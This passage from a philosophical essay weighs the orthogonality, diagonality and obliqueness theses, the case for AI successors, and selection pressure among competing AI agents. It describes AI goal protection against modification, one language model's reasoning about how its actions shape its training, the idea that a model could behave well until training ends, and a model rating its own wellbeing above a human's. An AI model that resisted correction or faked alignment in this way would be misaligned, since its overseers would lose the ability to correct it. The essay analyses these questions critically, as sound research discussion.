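This argument has some force against people who claim that humans matter more from every point of view, and whose only evidence is a strong feeling. It has much less force against Williams or Panickssery, who don't claim this. Their attachment to humanity, like the parental love in Land's argument, isn't a theory, so explaining its origin can't refute it.

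The evolutionary explanation of loyalty also threatens successionists' own values, just as Land's explanation threatened the love of thinking, because sympathy and the enjoyment of happiness evolved too. A successionist could try to show that sympathy survives critical reflection better than loyalty does. That would be a real argument, but it would depend on what people find when they reflect, and the evolutionary explanation could be the same whatever they find.

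Kulveit, by contrast, thinks ideas that ease tension tend to spread whether or not they are true, and explains the appeal of successionism this way. People who build advanced AI have usually heard that it could destroy humanity, and they also want to think of themselves as good. Others are sad about becoming obsolete, frightened of extinction or anxious not to end up on the wrong side of history. Successionism relieves all of this distress, because if it is right, the future will be good and AI developers are its heroes.

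The explanation is plausible, but Kulveit supports it mostly with quotations from successionists, which show what they believe but not why. A better test would compare AI developers with people who know just as much about AI but don't build it. If distress about their own work drives the belief, successionism should be more common among the developers, especially those who worry most about the risks. Even that result would not be conclusive, because people who already welcome artificial successors may be more likely to take jobs building them.

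Kulveit says he isn't assessing whether successionism is true, though he believes it is false and dangerous. One commenter objects that someone could write a very similar essay about AI safety, because believing that the world is in danger can also make people feel important and gives them a cause and a community. Kulveit replies that he has somewhat overlapping concerns about that movement.

His explanation is a reason to give less weight to the number of AI developers who favour succession, if many of them have a motive to believe in it. But a motive doesn't make a belief false. A surgeon may believe in an operation partly because she couldn't bear to think she had harmed hundreds of patients, and the operation may still work. Finding out would require looking at what happened to the patients.

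## Does greater intelligence change what a mind wants?

Loyalty to humanity would matter much less if intelligence reliably improved a mind's goals. A machine that started out wanting something pointless or cruel might, after enough thought, come to care about people without anyone having to bind it to human values. Land also expects intelligence to change goals, but he thinks minds end up wanting to think. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, an extremely intelligent mind could still want almost anything, so nobody can rely on intelligence to improve its goals.

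### Why almost any goal seems possible

The thesis fits Hume's view that reason alone never motivates anyone, but doesn't depend on it, partly because Bostrom uses "intelligence" in a narrow sense. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. When he plans ahead, the man prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit calls this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that the man could still be excellent at planning. A machine could have a similar gap in its concerns and still be far better than people at engineering.

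In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), the philosopher Stuart Armstrong defends the orthogonality thesis by considering what kinds of agents someone could build. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be less efficient, and goals so complicated that the agent would need twenty years to check what its goal was. He argues that highly intelligent agents could exist with more or less any other final goal.

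He begins with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that finds the best way to earn whatever reward someone specifies. No real computer could run AIXI. But suppose a being with its powers wanted paperclips and tried to design a machine that could exist in our world and make as many as possible. If it could succeed, an intelligent paperclip maximizer is possible. Someone who denies this has to say that even this designer would fail, as would a human society with a million years and enormous resources.

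*Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* objects that AIXI's intelligence depends on its embodiment, because AIXI can perform arbitrarily well or badly depending on the abstract computer that interprets its programs. This is a fair reason not to treat AIXI as pure intelligence, but a designer who wants paperclips can still choose a computer on which AIXI performs well. To rule out a goal, a critic would need to show that no computer allows AIXI to pursue it well.

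Armstrong starts his argument about human-level machines with the range of goals that people already have, from those of saints to those of serial killers. He extends this range with a thought experiment in which a man with a gun to his head works hard at something he cares nothing about, without becoming any less intelligent. A programmer could combine the gunman and the captive in one machine, where a simple component would measure progress towards some goal and punish the rest of the system whenever progress stalled.

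His argument about superintelligence uses an "oracle", a system that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. If people could build one, they could connect it to a human-level machine that wanted paperclips. The machine would ask the oracle about each available action and choose the one that led to the most paperclips. Together the two would act like a superintelligence that wanted paperclips. So anyone who thinks superintelligence is compatible with only a few goals must also think that nobody can build an oracle, or that an oracle would stop predicting accurately when used for the wrong purpose.

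These constructions are good arguments that the combinations are possible, but they are less informative about what happens over time. A critic could accept all of them and still argue that such a machine would drift away from paperclips as it improved itself. Armstrong answers that both the builders and the machine would try to prevent this. He also asks why anyone who expects goals to drift should expect them to converge, since accidents and faulty programming seem more likely to scatter them.

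The orthogonality thesis also concerns which minds are possible, not which are likely. Cars without brakes are possible, but hardly any exist because buyers want to be able to stop. Similarly, most advanced AI systems could turn out friendly because developers want friendly ones, or most could turn out dangerous because friendliness is hard to specify. Bostrom thinks it would probably be easier to build a machine that only wants to calculate pi than one with human values. That may be right, but it is a claim about engineering that the orthogonality thesis doesn't support.

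### Weak, strong, diagonal and oblique

Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is only that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. The strong form is that a goal makes such an agent no harder to build, except to the extent that the goal itself is hard to pursue.

Yudkowsky imagines aliens who offer people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they make. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and he infers that a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake wouldn't either. No payment would help anyone make the number of apples on a table both odd and even, so the orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that an agent could competently pursue that goal. The thesis would be false, though, if a paperclip maximizer needed a blind spot to keep it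 from noticing that paperclips are pointless, and if the blind spot made it worse at science than the people the aliens hired.

Taylor restates the strong form in terms of the length of a computer program:

length of agent ≈ length of intelligence + length of goal + a constant

Suppose the intelligent part of a program takes a million lines and most goals take a thousand. If the intelligent part contains tools for finding mathematical patterns, a goal of finding elegant patterns could reuse them and might take only fifty more lines. Goals that can reuse a mind's existing tools would then be easier to specify, and a search for short programs would find them more often. Taylor counts this against the strong form. It doesn't contradict the weak form, since the other goals are still possible.

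Diagonality, at the opposite extreme, is the claim that final goals converge as intelligence increases. Taylor worked out this formulation because Land, who talks of a "diagonal", never gives a precise one. The main difficulty is that the standard theory of ideal choice requires agents to pursue their goals consistently but doesn't specify which goals to have, so a perfectly consistent paperclip maximizer and an equally consistent stamp collector both satisfy it.

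Taylor's obliqueness thesis, from 2024, is that minds tend to change their values as they become more intelligent, but don't all end up with the same ones. Taylor therefore rejects both diagonality and strong orthogonality, and also denies that a mind divides neatly into beliefs that thinking corrects and values that it doesn't affect.

Taylor's model for this is logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which programs bet on them. A theorem prover gradually settles the bets, but some statements are undecidable, so it can never prove or refute them. The algorithm's probabilities for these statements keep shifting as they become more consistent with its other probabilities, but nothing forces them towards one correct answer. Taylor thinks values behave similarly when a mind reflects on them.

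### The reason to protect one's goals

The usual reply to the claim that greater intelligence changes a mind's goals is that the mind would prevent the change, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to murder people. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to a paperclip maximizer that could rewrite itself to promote the welfare of sentient beings. It would predict that this change would lead to fewer paperclips, so it would keep its goal.

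Bostrom describes several exceptions. An agent that can show others its goals might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, so that they will trust it. Another might already want to become more compassionate. A third might delete part of a complicated goal that takes up more storage than it is likely to be worth. People make such changes too, as when a couple who don't much like children decide to have one, knowing that they will come to love the child for its own sake. In each case the agent has reason to make the change given its present goals, so these examples show that goals can change, but not that intelligence pushes them in any particular direction.

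The reply assumes that the agent has definite goals, can foresee how a change would affect them, and has some control over the change. Taylor mostly disputes the first two assumptions.

### Preferences that contradict one another

An ideal expected-utility maximiser gives every possible outcome a probability and a value, and picks the action with the highest average value. In a complicated world, this takes more computation than any real machine can do. Real minds rely on shortcuts, and their preferences often conflict.

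Suppose a machine prefers gold to silver, silver to copper and copper to gold, and will pay a penny to swap one metal for another it prefers. A trader can lead it through all three swaps, leaving it with the metal it started with and three pennies poorer, and then do it again. A more intelligent version would notice and give up at least one of the three preferences. Taylor concludes that intelligence and values aren't independent, because very intelligent minds tend to have more consistent values than dull ones.

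A machine that protects its goals still can't keep all three preferences, and its existing preferences may not settle which one to drop. So Taylor is right that becoming more intelligent can change what a mind wants even when the mind would like to stay the same. But the change resolves an inconsistency, and nothing about it would lead a machine that cared only about metals to care about people. Bostrom also doubts that agents need to become fully consistent. He makes this point about beliefs, noting that an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker may lose little by leaving some of its beliefs inconsistent.

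Yudkowsky could defend the strong thesis by saying that circular preferences don't count as a goal. But the thesis would then apply only to minds that already have consistent goals, and it's doubtful that humans do.

### Trading beliefs against values

Taylor's next argument is that one pattern of behaviour can come from different combinations of beliefs and values. An expected-utility maximiser chooses the action *a* for which this sum is highest:

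Σ P(w) × U(a, w)

Here *w* stands for a possible state of the world, P(w) is the probability the agent gives it, and U(a, w) is how much the agent values the result of doing *a* in that state. Now pick any positive number f(w) for each state, multiply the probability by it and divide the value by it:

P′(w) = P(w) × f(w) / Z

U′(a, w) = U(a, w) / f(w)

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. When we multiply P′ by U′, f(w) cancels out, so every action's total is the old total divided by Z. The actions therefore stay in the same order.

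Two farmers, Ana and Ben, must decide whether to harvest today or wait a week for a bigger crop. The two possible states are storm and calm. Ben's numbers come from Ana's by setting f to 2 for a storm and 1 for calm, which makes Z equal to 1.5.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a storm | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Value of harvesting today if a storm comes | 60 | 30 |
| Value of harvesting today if it stays calm | 60 | 60 |
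| Value of waiting if a storm comes | 0 | 0 |
| Value of waiting if it stays calm | 100 | 100 |
| Expected value of harvesting today | 60 | 40 |
| Expected value of waiting | 50 | 33.3 |

Two farmers, Ana and Ben, both harvest today. Ben thinks a storm is more likely than Ana does, but he cares half as much about what he would save from one. They would also react the same way to a weather forecast if they agreed on how reliable it was, so a neighbour could watch them for years without learning which of them thought storms were more likely.

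Everyone agrees that intelligence constrains beliefs. Taylor thinks it is unlikely to leave values completely free, since an observer can redescribe part of an agent's beliefs as values. Taylor adds that Yudkowsky's story about aliens relies on the same kind of redescription, because it replaces a desire for paperclips with a belief that paperclips will bring a reward.

The trade does show that behaviour at one moment doesn't reveal an agent's values. But suppose Ben reviews his reasons for being pessimistic, finds them poor and lowers his estimate to 1/2 without changing his values. Harvesting today is now worth 45 to him and waiting is worth 50, so he waits while Ana harvests. The two farmers differed all along, and the difference appears when Ben changes his mind. So there can be a fact about what separates an agent's beliefs from its values, even if nobody can see it from outside. Taylor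 considers this argument weaker than the one about inconsistent preferences, which seems right.

Goal protection still faces a problem, because Ben can keep his values while correcting his beliefs only if something in his mind separates the two. A programmer could try to guarantee this by storing a machine's goal in a separate file. Taylor replies that such designs have a poor record in theoretical work. If one part of the system searches through huge numbers of possible programs, it may find one that has different goals and is a better agent than the system itself, and that program may take over. An intelligent machine would want to prevent this, much as a body guards against infection, but it might fail. Taylor also doubts that human brains keep values separate from beliefs and language, since arguing about morality often changes how people act.

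### Goals that lose their meaning

Taylor's most interesting argument is about what happens to a goal when a mind's picture of the world changes. A machine built to assume Newton's physics might have the goal of ringing a bell on every inhabited planet at the same moment. If it then discovered relativity, it would learn that observers moving at different speeds disagree about which distant events happen at the same moment, and that none of them is uniquely right. The machine would still want to ring the bells, but its goal would no longer pick out a definite state of the world. The phlogiston collector in Totschnig's argument faces a similar problem.

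Many goals survive such discoveries easily. People wanted warm houses before anyone knew that heat is the motion of molecules, and they could still want them afterwards, because the new theory only describes warm houses in more detail. Goals are harder to translate when the new picture of the world doesn't match the old one. A designer could tell the machine to choose the translation that distorts the old picture least, but someone then has to decide how to measure distortion. Taylor thinks this choice is itself a preference, which greater intelligence can't settle.

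A machine that wants to protect its goal will at least look for a way to translate it into a new picture of the world. Bostrom notes that an agent might rewrite its goal for this purpose. The machine could also avoid learning any physics, but that would leave it at a disadvantage in almost everything else. So the reply explains why the machine would try to keep its goal, but not what keeping it would mean.

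The original motive still limits how the bell-ringing machine can reinterpret its goal. The machine might define "simultaneous" relative to an observer at the centre of the galaxy, or settle for ringing all the bells within a century. It has no reason to decide that its goal was really human happiness. The argument is a good reason to doubt that goals will stay perfectly fixed, but a weak reason to expect them to improve.

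The same is true of another pattern Taylor describes, in which people who think hard about their values often notice symmetries. Someone who cares about suffering nearby, for example, may realise that distance doesn't make suffering any less bad. A paperclip maximizer could similarly conclude that paperclips in other galaxies count as much as those on Earth. Noticing symmetries tends to extend a concern a mind already has. This leaves open whether it could also reveal a moral truth to a mind with no such concern.

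### Evidence from language models

Current AI systems offer some evidence about these claims. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models on 500 written outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, and swapped the order of the options to reduce the effect of wording. They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers. In their statistical model, each outcome *x* has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the chance of choosing *x* over *y* is:

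P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal bell curve. For example, if *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has an average of 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76% of the time. The better these utilities predict a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

Larger models had more coherent preferences. One test measured how often a model's preferences formed a circle, like the one with gold, silver and copper. Random choices would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. This fits Taylor's claim that preferences become more consistent as intelligence grows.

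The models' preferences also became more alike with scale. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the cause is overlapping training data, which would weaken the apparent evidence for diagonality. Students who learn from the same textbook will agree more as they study harder, but this wouldn't show that every intelligent being would agree with the textbook.

The shared values were not always admirable. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They also trained a model to adopt the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and found that this reduced its political bias even in situations outside its training. Developers can evidently change some of a model's values without having to change its intelligence, as one would expect from the weak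 orthogonality thesis.

Later work casts doubt on how coherent these values are. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) changes the content of the options step by step and checks whether preferences change in the right direction. If a model dislikes a minor injury, it should dislike a serious one more. Models tested this way are substantially less coherent than earlier research suggested. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that the original results survived rephrasing and translation into seven languages, but these change only the form of a question. According to *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), a model resembles a population more than a single person, because its training gives it a range of possible values and the context affects which ones it expresses.

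It's also unclear how much these preferences influence what models do. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) offered models their highly ranked outcomes as rewards for good work. Direct encouragement could change the quality of their work, but the study concludes that a model's coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes motivate it in other settings.

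Goal protection also has some support. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rate futures in which their own preferences had reversed. Larger models tended to give lower ratings to futures that reversed their strongest preferences. The researchers caution that this doesn't show current models actively resist such changes.

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives a more direct example. While reading transcripts of routine tests, the researchers noticed that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions might affect its training. It considered, for example, that a bad action might be reinforced and become more likely later. Nobody had prompted this, and the tests didn't mention training or future models. Other models may do something similar, since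 *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* reports that models sometimes consider the effect on later versions and describe those versions as their future selves.

Goal protection requires this kind of reasoning, and a model with bad goals could use it to behave well until its training was over. But GLM-5.3 seemed to believe it was protecting the goals its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman think the habit probably grew out of the model's attempts during training to work out what would earn a reward. If so, the model might have started reasoning this way to score well, without having a settled goal.

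All of these models learned from human writing, and developers then trained them further to be useful to people, so they are poor evidence about minds in general. Their training data includes many arguments about fairness and many stories about machines that refuse to let anyone change them. The models could imitate either, and this would not show how intelligence affects goals. A better test would compare equally capable systems that learned from very different material. Chess programs are closer to this in one respect, because they went from weak play to far beyond any human without learning from essays on ethics. Armstrong quotes someone who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. A believer in diagonality can fairly answer that chess is too narrow a skill to count.

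### What each thesis would do for the unbound view

If the weak orthogonality thesis is true, a mind that chooses its own ends could choose terrible ones, however intelligent it is. Anyone who wants to leave advanced optimizers unbound therefore can't promise that they will choose well, and has to explain why the risk is acceptable. Yudkowsky points out that the thesis is also encouraging, because if almost any goal is possible, so is a machine that cares about people.

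Yudkowsky describes the thesis as a claim about which designs are possible, one that doesn't imply that all moralities are equally good. It leaves open what machines ought to want. A paperclip maximizer that takes someone apart for raw materials has calculated what leads to more paperclips, not judged that human life is worthless. Its success at that calculation is no evidence about right and wrong. For the same reason, the thesis can't show that binding machines to human values is justified. A cosmist could accept it completely and still think that an alien civilisation with no interest in people would be magnificent.

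Strong orthogonality would help people who favour binding a little more. If no goal makes an agent less capable, then a machine bound to care about people need not be any less intelligent, or any worse at science, than one that isn't. But the strong thesis faces better objections than the weak one, and if it is false, the result might not be good for anyone. According to Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano takes seriously the possibility that only some goals can stay stable in a powerful AI system, and that goals friendly to humans may not be among them. The stable goals might, for instance, concern only the system's own sensory data. In that case goals would depend on intelligence, and machines that care only about their own inputs could control the future.

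Diagonality would support the unbound view most strongly, at least as a prediction. If all sufficiently intelligent minds ended up with the same goal, nobody could bind them to a different one for long. Whether people should welcome this would depend on the goal. If it was thinking for its own sake, as Land hopes, someone who also values love and music would have a strong reason never to build such minds.

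Obliqueness counts against expecting today's human values to last unchanged once they are written into a machine, but it doesn't make the starting values irrelevant. Taylor guesses that values are only about three degrees away from being fully diagonal, but admits that it isn't clear what the number means. Even if superintelligent minds ended up alike in nearly every respect, they could still differ in whether they kept people alive.

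Taylor compares influencing the far future to steering a boat in a current. The crew won't get where they want to go by ignoring the current or by giving up on steering. Someone who accepts this comparison can still try to bind a machine by giving it values that people share and a way of revising them that people would endorse, and by checking the revisions while people can still understand them.

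## Does competition reward intelligence, and is the winner worth backing?

According to the obliqueness thesis, goals change as minds become more intelligent, but they don't all converge. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (April 2026), an essay by an admirer of Land who posts as lumpenspace, argues that competition gives this change a direction, since minds that value intelligence for its own sake should outlast minds with narrower goals. If that's right, a machine bound to human values may eventually lose that competition.

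### The selection argument

Lumpenspace concedes a great deal first. A brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible, a machine can understand human morality without caring about it, and a superintelligence may be indifferent to whether people survive. The dispute is about what happens to a machine's goal after it has redesigned itself many times among rivals doing the same. The argument has four steps:

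1. Many intelligent agents with different goals will redesign themselves and compete for resources.
2. A claw or a shell helps an animal in one kind of environment, but intelligence helps in nearly all of them, including new ones.
3. An agent with a narrow final goal pays a cost to keep it, which an agent that values intelligence avoids.
4. In a long contest, agents that pay this cost lose ground to agents that don't.

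The essay calls the disadvantage in the third step a "compute penalty", because preserving a fixed goal takes computing power that a rival could use to win. Like Taylor's bell-ringing machine, a paperclip maximizer has to translate its goal whenever its picture of the world changes. It also has to keep wanting paperclips after learning that the goal was an accident of its training, and refuse redesigns that would make it more adaptable but less devoted.

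Much of the competitive disadvantage of preserving a fixed goal looks small. A machine that plans to conquer the galaxy before making its first paperclip doesn't need an exact definition of a paperclip until it starts making them. It could store a description and a few samples until its rivals are gone. Refusing redesigns could be a greater disadvantage. If a better design has a 5% chance of corrupting the goal, a careful machine will stop to test it while a careless one pulls ahead.

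Valuing intelligence can also be a disadvantage. Suppose one company does research only when it expects the results to be profitable, while another loves research and does it regardless. The second will often spend too much on it. Lumpenspace could reply that nobody can foresee which knowledge will matter, so a love of learning is good preparation for surprises. But a patient paperclip maximizer could notice that open-ended research is often useful and do plenty of it for that reason, much as governments fund basic physics.

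Lumpenspace also offers human history as weak evidence that goals broaden as intelligence grows, since an urge to explore the next valley has developed into rockets and cosmology. However, Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, cites a study in which university-educated women had 35% lower reproductive fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling. Education isn't the same as intelligence, but the figure is a reason not to assume that selection favours people with intellectual interests.

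### Ants, means and ends

One commenter on the essay objects that ants are enormously successful without being clever. The commenter argues that huge numbers of simple programs might likewise overwhelm a few brilliant ones, because they could copy themselves using almost no resources and steal useful tricks from competitors. Lumpenspace replies that ants aren't competing with people to rule the universe, and that if they were, people could change the environment faster than ants could adapt.

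More intelligent competitors don't always win. People may be able to defeat ants, but they have fought mosquitoes and bacteria for generations without getting rid of them. Thinking uses energy, so when problems stay the same, an agent that thinks only as much as it must has more energy left to copy itself. Intelligence is most useful when circumstances keep changing. In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that there is any single ranking of competitors. For example, a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

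Even when the most intelligent agent wins, it needn't value intelligence for its own sake. One reader of the essay imagined a paperclip maximizer that improves its own mind for most of the universe's lifetime and starts making paperclips only near the end. Until then, its rivals might be unable to tell it from an agent that values intelligence itself.

This makes the argument hard to test. Lumpenspace says that several results would count against it:

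- increasingly capable models keep their literal training goals when their picture of the world changes;
- machines that modify themselves protect the goals they started with;
- agents with narrow goals routinely beat agents that optimise for intelligence in complex environments;
- reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals, in humans or in machines;
- a machine with a narrow goal takes control before selection has time to act.

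The list is to the author's credit, but the opposite results wouldn't confirm the argument. If reflection led a paperclip maximizer to love music instead, its narrow goal would have proved unstable, but intelligence wouldn't have become its goal. And if the winners of a contest all worked hard at becoming smarter, they might still want intelligence only as a means. To find out, someone would have to see what they did once they had no rivals.

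Lumpenspace treats the last result on the list as the strongest objection. A machine with a stupid goal might win so quickly that it becomes a singleton, a single decision-maker with no rival able to challenge it. Selection between rivals would then stop. Lumpenspace answers that the machine would still need intelligence to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't foresee.

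They do, but that only makes intelligence permanently useful as a means. And if no rival can replace the singleton, it can think a little less well than it might and still keep its position. Lumpenspace's answer works better if the singleton's own parts begin to compete. In the comments, the author mentions the British Empire, which dominated its world and then broke up while its parts kept competing. But the empire couldn't copy its most loyal officials or check that each new one had exactly the same aims as the last, and a machine might be able to do both.

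### Copying a rival's strategy

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gives a more general form of the idea that an agent can compete for means and keep its own ends. It considers an AI whose goals conflict with what people want. The assumption is that for any strategy this AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous one that would gain them about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence useful for many different goals.

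Suppose people and the AIs working for them control 99% of the world's resources, and a hostile AI controls 1%. The people could divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the hostile AI, and each group could copy the hostile AI's strategy. They should then expect to end up with about 99% of the future. If they cooperated, they might do better.

When the commenter Wei Dai questioned the idea, Christiano said he was assuming it for the sake of argument. One condition is that people can build AI that is as capable as the hostile kind and still works for them. Wei Dai doubts that even this is enough, because an AI that defers to its users will respect their mistakes, and users may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replies that they could ask the AI to acquire influence for them and make sure they stay in control of it. That seems sensible, but the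 AI would have to recognise a loss of control that its users might miss.

If the assumption holds, machines can compete on behalf of human values. Carlsmith expects human labour to become hopelessly uncompetitive, but he compares the situation to parents hiring a security guard to protect their children. The guard does the work, but the parents' love determines its purpose. A machine that cares about human happiness could fight for resources exactly as a paperclip maximizer would, and differ only in how it used them afterwards. Competition would then favour skill and patience, whatever the final goal.

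### Locusts

Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false. His main example is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose burning a galaxy would get an agent's probes to the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximizer would hesitate because it wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips, but the locust-like agent would burn it, having no other use for it.

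Carlsmith distinguishes the locust case from an ordinary arms race. Two countries that would both rather spend less on weapons have a reason to sign a treaty, and better technology might help them enforce it. Locusts have no reason to sign, because they enjoy burning resources and building weapons.

Carlsmith also lists less exotic handicaps. A good agent may refuse to lie or have to protect frail human bodies. An agent that doesn't care whether its descendants share its values can skip the work of ensuring that they do. This advantage resembles the most plausible part of lumpenspace's compute penalty, but it favours carelessness rather than intelligence. Carlsmith admits that choosing locusts as the example is "a little cheat-sy", since he can pick a competitor with any possible values. A real search might never produce locusts.

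Locusts are also a problem for lumpenspace, because if competition rewards any goal in its own right, growth seems a better candidate than intelligence. A member of Carlsmith's audience asked whether locusts would have to be intelligent. He answered that they would need to build spaceships and solve new problems, but granted that something simpler might succeed in some conditions. A locust would develop intelligence only as far as doing so helped it spread.

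### What a 1% advantage does

Suppose locusts and gardeners (agents that want to use resources for something good) begin with equal shares. In each step, the locusts' growth factor is 1% larger than the gardeners'. After *n* steps, the locusts have 1.01ⁿ times as much as the gardeners.

| Steps | Locusts' holdings for each unit the gardeners hold | Gardeners' share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
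| 100 | 2.7 | 27% |
| 500 | 145 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | about 21,000 | 0.005% |

Bostrom distinguishes two ways of being outcompeted. A group can run out of resources and die, or it can survive, and perhaps even grow, while its share of resources keeps shrinking. He considers the second outcome a disaster too, because the winners would use up resources that others could have put to better use.

But *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) points out that colonisation can't stay exponential, because every colony takes up space. Suppose there are a million star systems and each side starts with one. If the gardeners double their holdings in each step and the locusts multiply theirs by 2.02, the two sides will have claimed every system in about 19 steps, with the locusts holding about 55%. If owners can reliably defend what they have, the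 split stays there. The locusts would have to conquer the gardeners to reach 21,000 to 1.

Secure defence doesn't protect territory that nobody has reached yet. Suppose the two sides start ten light years apart, spread in all directions and keep whatever they reach first. If the locusts travel 1% faster, the gardeners get a ball of space about 500 light years in radius, and the locusts get everything outside it. The speed gap might be far smaller, though, because neither side can travel faster than light. If it were one part in a billion, the gardeners' ball would be about five billion light years in radius, ignoring the expansion of the universe.

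A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks there is perhaps an 80% chance that defenders have the advantage in space, and so estimates that letting locusts loose would lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith has met many people who are confident about this and is surprised by their confidence. Nobody has fought an interstellar war, so it's hard to see what could justify it.

### What unrestrained competition could remove

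In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models how competition would shape colonists at the edge of settled space. They travel from one "oasis", such as a star, to the next, and the first to arrive owns it. If each oasis launches N seeds, and one in A survives the journey, the number of colonies multiplies by N/A in each generation. If N/A were greater than 1 at the front, some colonists could give up a little growth to move faster, and their descendants would become the new front. So at a stable frontier N/A equals 1. A colony there might launch a million seeds, of which on average one survives to found another colony.

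This requires colonists with varied or changeable values, enough freedom to act on them, and enough time for selection to work. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that Hanson's colonists make short hops and so pass through many generations. Selection would have much less opportunity to change colonists who made a few very long journeys.

Hanson's model covers where colonists go and how fast, but not whether their lives are good. Bostrom considers that question in two scenarios, which both begin with people uploading their minds to computers and making many copies.

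In the first, uploads find they can save money by hiring specialised modules to do arithmetic, choose their words and eventually make decisions about their personal lives. Those who insist on doing these things themselves lose out to more efficient competitors. The economy may end up as a network of modules with no conscious minds in it. Bostrom calls this "an uninhabited society", however wealthy and technologically advanced it is. He objects to it because nothing could be good or bad for these modules, not because they are made of silicon.

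In his second scenario, the workers stay conscious, but competition leaves them no time for friendship, jokes or music. They spend their lives on repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

These scenarios seem remote partly because economies have been able to grow faster than populations, making people richer. That was possible because few people want as many descendants as possible and human children take years to grow up. Uploads and other digital minds could multiply far faster. Bostrom expects that, without limits on copying, their numbers would push incomes down to the minimum a mind needs to keep running.

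Art might survive as a way of showing off, like a peacock's tail. Bostrom doubts that this is reliable, since lenders already prefer bank statements to expensive watches as evidence of wealth, and advanced minds could let auditors inspect them directly. He doesn't predict either scenario, and uploads might turn out to work best as whole, human-like minds. But he argues that the process that produced consciousness and play won't necessarily preserve them.

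### Winning and deserving to win

Bostrom argues that evolution's success in turning bacteria into people doesn't show that it will keep doing well, because we would see a record like this even if it were mostly luck. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, anyone able to study the question would still live on a planet where it survived.

He also considers the idea that fitter agents deserve the world's resources more. If a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but nobody would call that a good result. Likewise, Sutton's premise that the most intelligent gain power is a reason to think they will probably win, but it doesn't show that their winning would be good.

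Some contests do reward merit. A good restaurant may drive out a bad one because customers choose where to eat, but it wins on merit only to the extent that customers judge well and the bad restaurant isn't allowed to sabotage it. Carlsmith adds that markets serve buyers in proportion to their money, so a market made up of unconscious paperclip and staple maximizers could run efficiently without benefiting anyone.

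Lumpenspace expects a real superintelligence not to waste the stars on paperclips when it could use them to gain "higher capacity for spending stars". But that capacity is only worth having if there is something worth using it for. Lumpenspace suggests elsewhere in the essay that understanding and beauty may not depend on human brains. That could be a reason to welcome the winner if it has them, but their being valuable doesn't show that they would survive competition.

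If unbound machines really would win, people who want machines to care about anything besides winning have a reason to limit the competition.

### A power strong enough to stop it

In Hanson (2008), the behaviour of people's descendants on the frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Bostrom sees two ways to protect minds that live well. People could prevent ruthless competitors from arising, but he thinks this might require a static society that forbids experiments and self-improvement. Or they could change which minds succeed, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep time for friendship and play.

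If one country subsidises music while its neighbours put everything into growth, they will eventually outgrow it, and the selection it stopped at home will operate between countries. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. This could be a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that enforces itself, and it might interfere very little in daily life.

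But Bostrom acknowledges that creating a singleton could also increase the risk of a permanent, global, oppressive regime, and in *What is a singleton?* (2006) he says that one could be good, bad or neutral. Carlsmith compares a power that suppresses future rivals to Cronus, who ate his children to stop them from overthrowing him. He adds that people who ask for more control usually imagine their favourite version of it, and may get a stagnant or incompetent one. He still thinks, tentatively, that the best futures would require substantial restraint on competition, at least from locusts.

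Someone in Carlsmith's audience proposed a narrower and safer restraint, which would allow every set of values except the locusts'. Inspectors might then only have to stop people from launching self-copying spacecraft with locust values, and could leave most of life alone. Carlsmith agrees that this would help if few kinds of values have a locust's advantage. But a single secret launch could defeat the ban, so inspectors would have to watch everyone capable of one. That much surveillance would be very useful to a tyrant. If a machine did the inspecting, people would need to bind it more reliably than any other machine.

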